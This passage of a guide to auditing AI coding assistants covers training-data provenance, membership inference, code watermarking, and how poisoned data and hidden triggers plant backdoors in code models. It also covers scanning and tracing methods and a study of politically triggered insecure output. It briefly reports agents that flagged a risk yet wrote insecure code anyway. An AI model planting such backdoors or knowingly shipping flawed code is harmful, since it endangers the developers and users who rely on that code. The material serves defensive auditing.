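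Some flaws could be easier to catch because the agent has already identified them. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent identified the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway, often adding only a comment or a warning. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness stop the agent from finishing until someone has dealt with the risk. If a product can't do this, an auditor can search a sample of session transcripts for such warnings and check whether anyone acted on them before the code was merged.

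## What can be learned about the source and content of the training data?

The model behind an assistant learned to write code from a very large collection of existing code, much of it typically scraped from public repositories. Training-data provenance is the record of where this material came from and on what terms. An auditor would like it to answer six questions:

- Sources: Which repositories, websites and datasets did the developer use?
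- Licences and consent: Did the authors' licences permit this use, and did the developer respect requests to be left out?
- Personal data and secrets: Could the model reproduce somebody's email address or password?
- Known-vulnerable code: Did the model learn from old versions of code with flaws that researchers have since found?
- Collection date: Which library versions and security fixes are too recent for the model to have seen?
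- Customers' code: Did the developer add code that customers had sent to the assistant?

The auditor may have the dataset itself, only the vendor's documents, or nothing but the model.

| Question | Open dataset | Vendor documents only | Model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Check the recorded origin of each file | Main datasets and largest websites | Weak evidence about particular files, unless the author marked them beforehand |
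| Licences and consent | Compare a sample with the original repositories | The vendor's account of its policy | No direct evidence |
| Personal data and secrets | Scan the files | A description of the filters, at best | Only what testers can get the model to reproduce |
| Known-vulnerable code | Search for the old versions | Usually nothing | Flaws in the output, which may have other causes |
| Collection date | Dates in the records | The period of collection | Clues from which library versions the model knows |
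| Customers' code | Search for it | The contract and a general statement about user data | Weak evidence, as for other sources |

### Checking an open dataset

A few developers publish their training data. The Stack, a public collection of source code, is a documented source of training data for the StarCoder models, and Dolmino is the collection used in a later stage of training for the open model OLMo 3. An auditor can download such a collection and examine the files.

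To check licences, the auditor draws a random sample of files and compares the licence recorded for each with the one in the original repository and any notice in the file itself. These can differ, because a project with a permissive licence may contain a file copied from a project with a stricter one. If 6 of 300 sampled files have the wrong licence, a corpus of 10 million files probably contains around 200,000 such errors. The auditor can also take names from the developer's opt-out list and search the corpus for those people's repositories.

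Duplicates matter because a model is more likely to memorise code that appears repeatedly in its training data, and because deleting one copy at an author's request leaves the others. Identical files have the same hash, so they are easy to find. To find near-duplicates, a program can compare short runs of tokens, which catches copies with small edits. It can also compare embeddings, which catches code that does the same thing but is written differently.

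*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) searched the Python code in Dolmino for near-duplicates in both text and meaning. Functions that OLMo 3 later reproduced almost word for word had 4.8 textual near-duplicates on average, compared with 0.2 for functions that it did not reproduce. Functions whose behaviour it reproduced in different words had 83 near-duplicates in meaning, compared with 14. Removing only textual copies therefore leaves much of the repetition in place.

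The auditor should also scan the files for secrets, report any apparent credential to its owner and never try it out. To look for known-vulnerable code, the auditor can take the code that developers replaced when they fixed, say, 50 widely copied vulnerabilities, and count how often the old versions appear. This is more practical than general static analysis, which would produce far too many false alarms on a corpus this large. Any matches suggest which flaws to test for in the assistant's output, though they don't show that the model will write the same flaws.

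The auditor also has to establish which data the model was trained on, because developers filter the corpus, repeat parts of it and add more data in later stages. OLMo 3, for example, was trained on one collection of educational code in two stages. The auditor should ask for the training logs and a hash of the exact dataset used in each stage.

### The EU's public summary

Most vendors of commercial assistants don't publish their data, so the auditor has to rely on documents. The EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to publish a summary of the training content. This applies to open-source models too, and covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary has to contain:

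| Type of data | The provider must disclose | The provider may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of large ones | The names of smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Limited information | Most details of the agreements |
| Other private datasets | The names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | The names of the rest |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the collection period, the types of content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other domains, and the individual pages and files |
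| User data | Minimal information about data from the provider's products and services | Whose data it was |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, if they are on the market, or a description of other models | The generated data |

The provider also has to give the total amount of text, images and other kinds of data, but only within one of three very broad ranges for each. It doesn't have to disclose how much came from each source. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

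These rules can help a newspaper find out whether a developer scraped its website. They are much less useful for code, because a single entry for "github.com" could cover millions of repositories under many different licences. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain missing from the list, but the answer would not show which repositories they scraped.

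A company that modifies another company's model may limit its summary to the data it added, but the summary has to name the original model. The auditor of an assistant built on a modified model therefore needs both companies' summaries. Neither will show whether the vendor trained on a particular customer's code.

These obligations have applied since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that the office can now demand documents, evaluate models, obtain access to them, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

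The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes a change from the previous year's cooperative supervision. Mätzler says the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out assessing the data work by work or checking whether a model was trained on specific content. A complete summary is therefore evidence that the provider met a disclosure duty, but not that it had the right to use the data.

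### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list of components in a software bill of materials. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of minimum elements for such lists, which the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries had agreed on. The elements fall into seven groups, which cover the list itself, the system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

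The dataset group has ten elements: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. Provenance includes who created the data and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. Sensitivity includes whether the dataset contains personal data or copyrighted material.

This is more detailed than the EU summary in several ways. For instance, a hash lets an auditor confirm that two documents refer to the same file, even if the auditor can't open it. But the ten elements don't include a collection date, which the EU summary covers for scraped data, or anything about known-vulnerable code. The licence element links to the dataset's licensing document, although the files in a code corpus may have thousands of authors and many different licences.

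The larger limitation is that the G7 elements are voluntary, and the document states that they create no requirements or legislation. The group also warns that a bill of materials does little for security unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

A deployer can still use the ten elements as a questionnaire. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), which applies to AI and other software, says organisations buying software should request a bill of materials. The auditor can record "unknown" wherever the vendor declines to answer. A vendor that gives a dataset's name but no hash, source or licence has disclosed very little, and the "unknown" entries show this clearly to whoever approves the purchase.

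### Membership inference

An auditor who has neither the dataset nor useful documents can try membership inference, which means inferring from the model's responses whether its developer trained it on a particular piece of code. The simplest method uses the probability that the model assigns to each token of the code, given the tokens before it. If these probabilities are unusually high, the code may have been in the training data.

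But a model can also predict simple code that it has never seen. In Python, for example, "in" usually follows "for i". More elaborate methods therefore compare the score with a baseline, such as a smaller model's score for the same code.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, tested nine methods for detecting training data on eight open models with between 1.1 and 33 billion parameters. Their benchmark, CodeSnitch, contains 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++, half from two collections known to have been used to train some of the models and half from code written after the models' release. The table gives average results for Python. AUC is the chance that a method scores a random function from the training data above a random function from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the share of training functions each method detected when it wrongly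 flagged 5% of the others.

| Method | What it measures | AUC | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How predictable the code is | 0.612 | 10.6% |
| zlib | The same, adjusted for how well the code compresses | 0.589 | 9.5% |
| Min-K% | Only the 30% least predictable tokens | 0.608 | 10.3% |
| Min-K%++ | The same, with each token's score normalised | 0.595 | 11.5% |
| Reference | The difference from a smaller model's score | 0.583 | 14.0% |
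| Neighbor | The difference from the scores of slightly altered copies | 0.574 | 9.0% |
| ReCaLL | The change in score when unseen code comes first | 0.796 | 28.1% |
| CodeMI | Patterns learned from the completions of stand-in models | 0.511 | 0.0% |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | How completions change when the prompt is rewritten | 0.565 | 9.0% |

Eight of the nine methods did little better than chance. ReCaLL appeared to do much better, but Li and colleagues suspect that it benefited from the age of the code. The unseen code that ReCaLL put before each function dated from 2024 or later, as did the functions from outside the training data, so it may have helped the model predict those functions for reasons unrelated to memory.

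A later experiment supports this concern. Li and colleagues kept the same models and the same functions from the training data, but replaced the comparison functions from outside the training data with newer ones. The AUC for perplexity rose from 0.578 with the original comparison functions to 0.629 with code from late 2025 and 0.738 with code from 2026. The models' memorization of their training data had not changed, so the method was partly detecting unfamiliar new code. Across the same three comparisons, ReCaLL's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.679, then rose to 0.730.

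The labels are also uncertain. No public document shows that the developers of the two CodeLlama models used either collection, yet perplexity scored higher on those models than on any of the others. The developers may have used much the same public code, or the method may again have been responding to something else.

Small edits weaken the evidence further. When the researchers renamed variables and rewrote some statements in the training functions, perplexity's AUC on one StarCoder model fell from 0.608 to 0.466, which is worse than chance. Cleaning up the code before the test reversed part of the drop.

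Detection generally improved with model size, so these methods might work better on the much larger models in commercial assistants. But most of the methods need the probability the model assigns to each token, which commercial services typically don't show to users. An auditor who can get these probabilities should compare the company's code with code of the same age and style that the model hasn't seen, and treat a high score as a reason to ask the vendor questions.

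### Functional memorisation and licence risk

A different approach is to ask the model to complete a function and see whether it reproduces the original. Older tests of this kind looked for matching text. Meeus and colleagues looked for matching behaviour, because a model might reproduce the logic of a function with new variable names and a different structure. They call this functional memorisation, and tested for it as follows:

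1. They took functions from the training data of four open models and selected those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules.
2. They gave the model the first line of each function and the code before it, and let the model write the rest.
3. They gave the same prompt to an earlier version of the model, from before the relevant training stage.
4. A coding agent ran the original and both new versions on about ten different inputs and compared the results.

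A function counted as functionally memorised if the later model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of inputs without closely matching its text, and the earlier model's version did not behave like the original. In one example, the original contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model reproduced these values in a completely restructured function that behaved like the original on 80% of inputs, while the earlier model's version never did.

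Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met this definition, depending on the model and language. For the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, a text comparison missed 92% of the functions flagged by the behavioural test. Text comparison found different cases, about two thirds of which did not behave like the original.

The earlier model is an imperfect comparison because the later one also had other training that may have made it a better programmer, so some of the matches may reflect skill rather than memorization. The test also requires the original code and an earlier version of the model, so a vendor could run it but a deployer of a closed model could not.

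Running the code took two minutes per function in Python and five in Rust. Language models can compare functions faster, and the best one found 68% of the behavioural matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the other functions. Because matches are rare, a person would still need to check the results. If 2% of 5,000 functions were true matches, the model would find about 68 of those 100 and wrongly flag 49 others.

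A deployer's main concern is that an assistant might put somebody else's code into the company's product without the licence. Even permissive licences usually require a copyright notice, and some others require anyone who distributes a modified program to publish its source code. An auditor can compare a sample of shipped code with public repositories and check the licence of each close match. The auditor should also read the contract's terms on copyright claims, including any conditions the company must meet.

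This comparison would miss most functional memorisation, but a functional match may not be a legal problem. Meeus and colleagues say that leaking any function they selected would violate intellectual property. That seems too strong, because copyright generally protects how a program is written, not what it does. The risk is greater if the logic came from confidential code, which trade-secret law may protect. The rates come from prompts that contained the original code around each function. Developers seldom type such prompts by accident, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

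### Marking code before publication

An author who plans ahead can get much stronger evidence. Suppose a repository has 20 places where either of two variable names would work equally well. The author flips a coin for each place, publishes the chosen name and keeps the other private. Later, the author checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published name or the private one in each place.

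If the developer never trained the model on this code, the model can't know how the coins landed. It may prefer some names to others, but in each place it has a 50% chance of preferring the published one. The probability that it does so in 17 or more of the 20 places is:

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 = 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.13%

The four numbers on the left are the numbers of ways to get 17, 18, 19 and 20 matches. A result this unlikely is good evidence that the model's training data included the published version. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size, the code's age or its predictability, because the author made the choices at random.

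*RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends this method from two variants to 100. Its program identifies variable names that another language model cannot easily predict, lists 100 alternatives that are about equally likely, and picks one at random for the published code. It changes at most one name per 100 lines. To test a model, the auditor ranks the 100 names from most to least likely, using the probabilities the model assigns to them, and notes the rank of the published name. If the model was not trained on the code, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely, so the ranks for 20 marks should add up to about 1,010. A total below about 800 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

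Qu and colleagues tested RepoMark by training three small models on collections that included marked repositories. With a 5% limit on false alarms, RepoMark detected 92% of the marked repositories in one of the main tests, compared with 54% for a version with two variants and 19% for the best membership inference method. It detected 74% of repositories with only ten files and 100% of those with 50 or more. When the researchers simulated a developer who renamed variables to hide the marks, RepoMark still detected about two thirds of the repositories.

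A human reviewer might well question some of the marks, such as one example from Qu and colleagues in which a variable for an inventory count becomes "patch". They describe the marks as hard to notice, but they base this mainly on statistical measures. Marking could also break the code. Another of their examples renames a field in a database model, and other files may still refer to that field by its old name, so an author should run the project's tests after marking it.

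A limit of 5% is also too lenient if many people use the test. If 1,000 authors tested a model that had never seen their code, about 50 would get a false positive. An author who plans to accuse a company should use a much stricter limit and set it before running the test. Even then, a positive result doesn't show whether the use was lawful or where the developer got the code, since someone else may have copied the repository.

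RepoMark can't help with code that the author published without marks, and it needs the model's scores for the alternative names. For a closed model, Qu and colleagues suggest that a court could order the vendor to provide those scores. A company could also mark the private code it sends to an assistant, to find out later whether the vendor trained on it. To check, the company would need the vendor's cooperation, unless their contract already guarantees access to the scores.

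### Why a negative result proves little

The random choices an author makes when marking code limit the rate of false alarms for any model. The test may still miss training that did take place, for example if the model's developer used the code only once among trillions of tokens, gave it little weight or renamed its variables. Qu and colleagues measured their detection rates on models with at most 6 billion parameters that saw each file twice. Nobody knows how well those rates carry over to a commercial model with an undisclosed training process.

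Negative results from membership inference are even weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model was trained on a certain function. In CodeSnitch, perplexity detected 10.6% of the training data with a false alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, a negative result lowers the probability only to 48%. A positive result would raise it to 68%, but only if the comparison code was a fair match.

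Asking the assistant to reproduce the code has the same problem. If it prints a long random string that exists only in the company's private repository, and the tester used a new account with no access to that repository, the string almost certainly came from training data. If it doesn't print the string, the model may have been trained on the string without memorizing it, or a filter may have removed it from the output. An auditor should therefore report that the test "found no evidence of use" and state how much use the test could have detected.

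### Secrecy and confidential access

Vendors have reasons not to publish their training data. The choice and mixture of sources affect how good a model is, and competitors could copy them. The Commission accepted this argument when it left the exact mixture out of the template. Publishing the corpus would also spread any personal data and passwords that the filters missed, and a full list of sources could show attackers where to plant malicious examples. Disclosure can also invite lawsuits, which is probably an important reason, though a less sympathetic one.

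Most of these objections are to publication, and don't apply to an auditor who examines the records on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could bring fingerprints of the client's files and have the vendor search the corpus for them. The search should include some public files known to be in the corpus and some new files that can't be in it. If it misses the known files, its other results can't be trusted. The auditor can compare the hashes of the searched corpus with those in the training logs to confirm that the vendor searched the right data.

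A search of the vendor's logs could support the conclusion that the vendor did not use the client's code, which a test of the model could not. The search would still miss heavily rewritten copies and any data absent from the logs, and the auditor would have to trust that the vendor had not altered the logs. The AI Office can already demand documents and access to models, but it doesn't do this kind of search for individual rights holders.

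A single deployer has little power to demand confidential access, and a vendor could not host a separate inspection for every customer. One independent firm could run the searches for many customers and tell each one only how many matches it found. Until vendors offer something similar, a deployer worried about its own code can better protect it by signing a contract that forbids training on it and by not sending its most sensitive files to the assistant.

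## Can poisoned training data be detected from the model's behaviour?

Even a complete record of where a model's training data came from would not show whether someone had planted malicious examples in it. An auditor who can't search the data can only test the model. Tests can reveal some kinds of poisoning, but they can easily miss a model that misbehaves only under conditions the auditor didn't think to try.

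### How a model learns to respond to a trigger

A code model learns to continue code the way its training examples did. If an attacker adds enough examples in which a certain context leads to insecure code, the model may suggest the same code to a programmer working in that context. Schuster, Song and colleagues demonstrated this in *You Autocomplete Me* (2021) by poisoning two completion models to recommend weak encryption. The attack was not very stealthy, because the bad suggestion appeared whenever a programmer used an encryption function.

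Later researchers added a trigger, which turns the poisoned behaviour into a backdoor. The model learns from some examples to write insecure code after the trigger, and from others to write secure code when the trigger is absent, so it behaves normally in most tests.

The trigger can occur in everyday work. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, fine-tuned an open model to leave out input checks when the programmer's file followed a particular formatting style. On real scripts, the model wrote vulnerable code 90.9% of the time when the file had that style and 5.8% of the time when it didn't. The original model's rate was 3.4% in both cases. In another test, instructions to avoid the flaw made no difference. The attack worked less well for SQL injection, where the rates were 35.3% with the style and 1.1% without it.

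An auditor who tested this model with unformatted code would have found little wrong. Many projects enforce one style with an automatic formatter, so an auditor should run test files through the company's own formatter first.

In this attack, the attacker trains and publishes the whole model. An outsider who wants to poison someone else's model has to get poisoned examples into its training data, for instance by putting them in public repositories that the developer will scrape.

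### The 250-document study

Earlier studies usually assumed that an outside attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

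The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of 260 billion tokens. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish rather than insecure code after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this effect partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as backdoors in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

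Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a different backdoor could. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on data that was up to 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. When the trigger appeared, the agents sometimes issued a command chosen by the attacker.

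The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt. At the highest level of poisoning, the largest model issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. Larger models were more vulnerable. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests.

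Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 used in the gibberish study. The command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run with the less effective type of trigger. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a more harmful attack would need. The researchers planted only one fixed command and leave open whether poisoning could make an agent write subtle flaws suited to each codebase.

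### Scanning a model from outside

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, first published in March 2026) describes CodeScan, a method that looks for poisoning without access to the model's weights, its training data or the trigger. CodeScan relies on the observation that a poisoned model tends to complete the attacker's code once it has the first token, even if the trigger is absent. The scan therefore tries one possible first token after another.

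The tester has to choose the types of flaw in advance. For each type, the tester prepares 20 pieces of ordinary code that stop just before a security-sensitive line. The scan then goes as follows:

1. The program adds the same token to the end of all 20 prompts, and the model continues each one for up to 60 tokens.
2. The program reduces each line of the output to its structure, ignoring variable names and fixed values, and groups completions with the same structure.
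3. It keeps the largest group if that group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next. Otherwise, it checks how evenly the completions are spread across the groups, and either drops the token or keeps the two largest groups.
4. It repeats this line by line, then reconstructs the code that the remaining completions share.
5. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, checks the shared code for the chosen flaw. If it finds the flaw, the scan reports the model as poisoned. If not, the program moves on to the next token.

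The third step measures spread by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of completions in group i. With K groups, the maximum of H is log₂ K, and the program drops the token if H is above 85% of that maximum. For example, if 20 completions form groups of 14, 4 and 2, the program keeps the group of 14. If they form four groups of five, H is 2, which is the maximum, so the program drops the token.

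Yan and colleagues tested their scan on 117 models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters. They had made the poisoned models themselves, using four kinds of attack and three types of flaw, including cross-site scripting and disabled certificate checks. The scan flagged all 84 of the poisoned 7B models and recovered the right flaw in 81. It also wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean ones (7.4%), whereas an earlier method designed for ordinary text flagged 70% of them. A scan took just under an hour on average.

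With only 27 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Even at 7.4%, most flagged models would be clean if poisoning is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are poisoned and the scan catches them all. It would also flag about 73 clean models, so only about one in eight flagged models would be poisoned. Each of these scans covered a single type of flaw, and checking for ten would give more chances of a false alarm.

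The scan can also mistake common insecure code for a sign of poisoning. One of the three flaws, code that accepts connections on every network interface, is common in tutorials, so clean models often wrote it. The researchers had to set the checker to ignore its usual form. They could do this safely because they knew what their own attacks looked like, but an auditor would not know which insecure patterns to exclude.

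The scan flagged all six of the larger poisoned models, which had up to 34 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test any clean models of that size. When they planted three versions of the same flaw in one model, the scan missed one version. They also produced insecure code that the checker failed to recognise, so the reliability of a clean result depends on the checker.

The method would be harder to use on a commercial assistant, which may not let the tester choose the first token of the answer. Scanning a full 50,000-token vocabulary for one type of flaw would also take a million completions. The method is currently probably most useful to companies that download an open code model and run it themselves.

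### Tracing a bad completion to its training examples

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method that looks for the training examples behind a suspicious completion after a developer has caught it. The method is designed for the company that fine-tuned the model. It needs the prompt, the bad completion and the whole fine-tuning dataset, but not the internal records of the training run.

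First, a language model writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, including other ways to write the same code. Next, the program splits every training file into functions, computes an embedding for each function, and selects the 500 files containing the functions most similar to the bad code. Finally, the language model compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

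The researchers mixed 20 poisoned files (140 for one type of attack) with 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three types of flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time. Tracing one completion cost about 33 cents and took less than a minute.

In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 clean files out of 80,000 (0.05%). Because the collection had only 20 poisoned files, about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Deleting 40 clean files does little damage to a dataset, but accusing the people who wrote them would be a serious mistake. The method shows that a file contains similar unsafe code, not that its author meant to poison the model or that the file caused the completion.

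Gao and colleagues also assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning, so CodeTracer would not trace a backdoor planted in the original training data. They assume that users report bad completions honestly, and suggest that a person review the reports. An organisation that deploys a commercial assistant can't run CodeTracer, but it can make this kind of investigation possible by saving the exact prompt, the completion and the model version. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code has the necessary data and could run CodeTracer itself.

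### The test of DeepSeek-R1

Some models write worse code in certain contexts even though nobody is known to have poisoned them. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers ran the model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add.

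Researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 unrelated settings, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A language model then rated the security of each answer. In a check against a person's ratings of 85 answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

Without added context in the prompt, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike describes it as an increase of almost 50%, which some readers could take to mean that half the code was insecure.

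Each setting produced 250 answers, so the gap is about 20 more vulnerable answers. If the answers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers tried 120 settings besides the baseline, and if none had an effect, about six would still differ significantly at the usual 5% level. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects the researchers picked out especially bad results, because their report gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

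Chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. CrowdStrike found significant effects for several subjects that are politically sensitive in China, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, and a smaller version of R1 often showed stronger effects. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Some effect is therefore plausible, though its size is uncertain.

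The researchers think DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. They suggest the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups. The researchers say they lack the information to confirm this.

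The test can't show intent, because deliberate sabotage and an accidental side effect could produce the same number of flaws. The effect was much smaller than that of the formatting trigger, which raised the rate from about 6% to 91%, but a weak backdoor could also produce a small rise. Evidence of intent would have to come from a source such as DeepSeek's training data or internal instructions. The results apply only to R1 and the smaller version, so a company that uses a newer model would need to repeat the test.

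### What a deployer can test

A company can adapt this test to any model. The auditor takes tasks from the company's work and runs each one twice, first with a neutral prompt and then with one that includes details that would normally be present, such as the company's name, country, products and internal libraries. The auditor should hide which prompt produced the code from the person or program that rates it.

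Choosing a few settings in advance is better than trying hundreds and reporting the worst. The auditor would need about 410 independent answers per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. Detecting a strong backdoor would take far fewer answers, provided the prompts contained the trigger.

Running the same prompts on a second model can help auditors interpret the results. If only one model produces a particular flaw, the auditor has reason to investigate it further. If both do, the cause may be a bad habit common in public code, but both developers could also have scraped the same poisoned files. For a fine-tuned model, the most useful comparison is with the model it was built from, since a flaw that appears only after fine-tuning probably came from that stage.

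If the company downloads a model, it should compare each file's hash with the one the publisher lists. As with a digital signature, a match doesn't show that the file is safe. In the attack Tran and colleagues describe, the attacker publishes the poisoned model openly, so the hashes would match. Recording the hash also lets an auditor confirm later that the company still uses the model it tested. A company that uses a model through a provider's API can't check this.

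Testing the model alone can also miss poisoning in the tools around it. Some assistants use a separate search model to find example code for the prompt. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a poisoned search model can lead a clean code model to write vulnerable code. The auditor should therefore test the whole assistant as developers use it.

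### What stays hidden

No number of ordinary prompts can rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. An auditor can use a run of clean results to calculate an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves, but the bound applies only to similar prompts, not to ones with the trigger. Prompts that resemble the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor made the model switch from English to German, but phrases similar to the trigger rarely caused the switch.

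CodeScan doesn't require the tester to guess the trigger, but it works only for types of flaw that the tester has chosen and the checker can recognise. Models trained on clean data also write many flaws, so an auditor who finds a missing permission check usually can't tell from the code whether anyone planted it.

A deployer can still limit the harm without knowing the cause by using the same code review, sandboxes and permissions that guard against ordinary mistakes and prompt injection. Hu and colleagues consider controlling what an agent does more practical than guaranteeing clean training data.

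## How is an audit carried out in practice?

Companies almost never publish a full audit of how they use AI code assistants. Security firms and researchers publish reviews of products, but these leave out the settings, credentials and merged code of any particular customer. The main example here is therefore an invented company, Larkfield, which sells warehouse software and has 400 developers. Every developer has the two approved assistants, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot in VS Code. One agent also runs in the company's build pipeline, where it sorts the bug reports that customers file in a public repository.

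Larkfield hires an outside firm for 48 person-days:

| Stage | People | Access | Output | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and authorisation | Lead auditor, head of engineering, lawyer | Contracts, vendors' testing rules | Signed scope, permissions, a contact who can stop the tests | 3 |
| Inventory | Auditor, IT staff | Device, licence and network records | List of assistants, versions, accounts and owners | 4 |
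| Documents | Auditor | Vendors' reports and terms, company policy | Criteria, and claims to test | 3 |
| Settings | Auditor, IT staff | A sample of laptops, repository settings | Settings in force on each machine | 6 |
| Traffic capture | Auditor | Test laptops with a proxy | Record of what each address received | 4 |
| Tests in an isolated copy | Two testers, build engineer | Copy of the pipeline with canary secrets | Logs of every run | 10 |
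| Sampling of merged code | Auditor, senior developer | Read access to code and review records | List of suspected flaws | 8 |
| Triage | A tester who didn't make the finding, code owners | All the evidence | Confirmed findings with severity and owner | 4 |
| Report | Lead auditor | All the evidence | Full report and a short version for managers | 3 |
| Repair | Larkfield's engineers, vendors if necessary | Live settings and code | Fixes, and reasons for anything left alone | Larkfield's own time |
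| Retest | Tester | Same as for the original tests | Result for each fix | 3 |

### Scope and authorisation

The signed scope lists the systems, the dates and the parts of the deployment that the auditors will examine. Larkfield can authorise tests on its own laptops and repositories, but not on the servers of Anthropic, GitHub or Microsoft, which the assistants contact in every session.

Microsoft's testing rules apply to customers as well as outside researchers. Microsoft encourages testers to try to break through an AI system's boundaries, including restrictions in the system prompt, but only in their own accounts or accounts whose owners have agreed. Testers may not extract training data, use other people's credentials, or exploit a flaw further once they have demonstrated it. Microsoft may interrupt a test even if it follows the rules.

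The rules exclude GitHub, which has its own. GitHub's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, covers Copilot's coding agent. GitHub asks for evidence that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository or that its changes skipped a required review. Flaws in Copilot's chat extension and inline suggestions for VS Code go to Microsoft instead, so auditors need to read both companies' rules. GitHub also states that it can't authorise tests on behalf of third parties.

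Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers the internet-facing systems that Anthropic owns or controls. The company's bounty programme excludes problems with what the model writes, such as harmful content, and Anthropic gives a separate address for reporting those. Bounty rules are written for researchers looking for new flaws, and may not cover a customer's questions about testing its own deployment. Larkfield's lead auditor writes to each vendor with the accounts, dates and planned tests, and keeps the replies with the signed scope.

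The auditors may need permission for their own tools too, because the safeguards on AI models can block legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reduces these interruptions for approved testers. Penetration testing falls under its Red Team Access tier, which is open only to organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks, but warned in October 2026 that reviews were taking longer. A firm that works for clients also needs separate approval for client work, which takes about another week.

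Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the programme, except that customers with an exemption can use zero retention for internal work. Larkfield therefore has to agree that Anthropic may retain any of its code that the auditors put into their prompts. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* is a similar programme that prohibits unauthorised testing. Under its contract terms, giving false information on the application form is a material breach.

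### Inventory, documents, settings and traffic

The inventory turns up a third assistant on 22 laptops. Larkfield removes it rather than pay for a longer audit, and the auditors record the decision.

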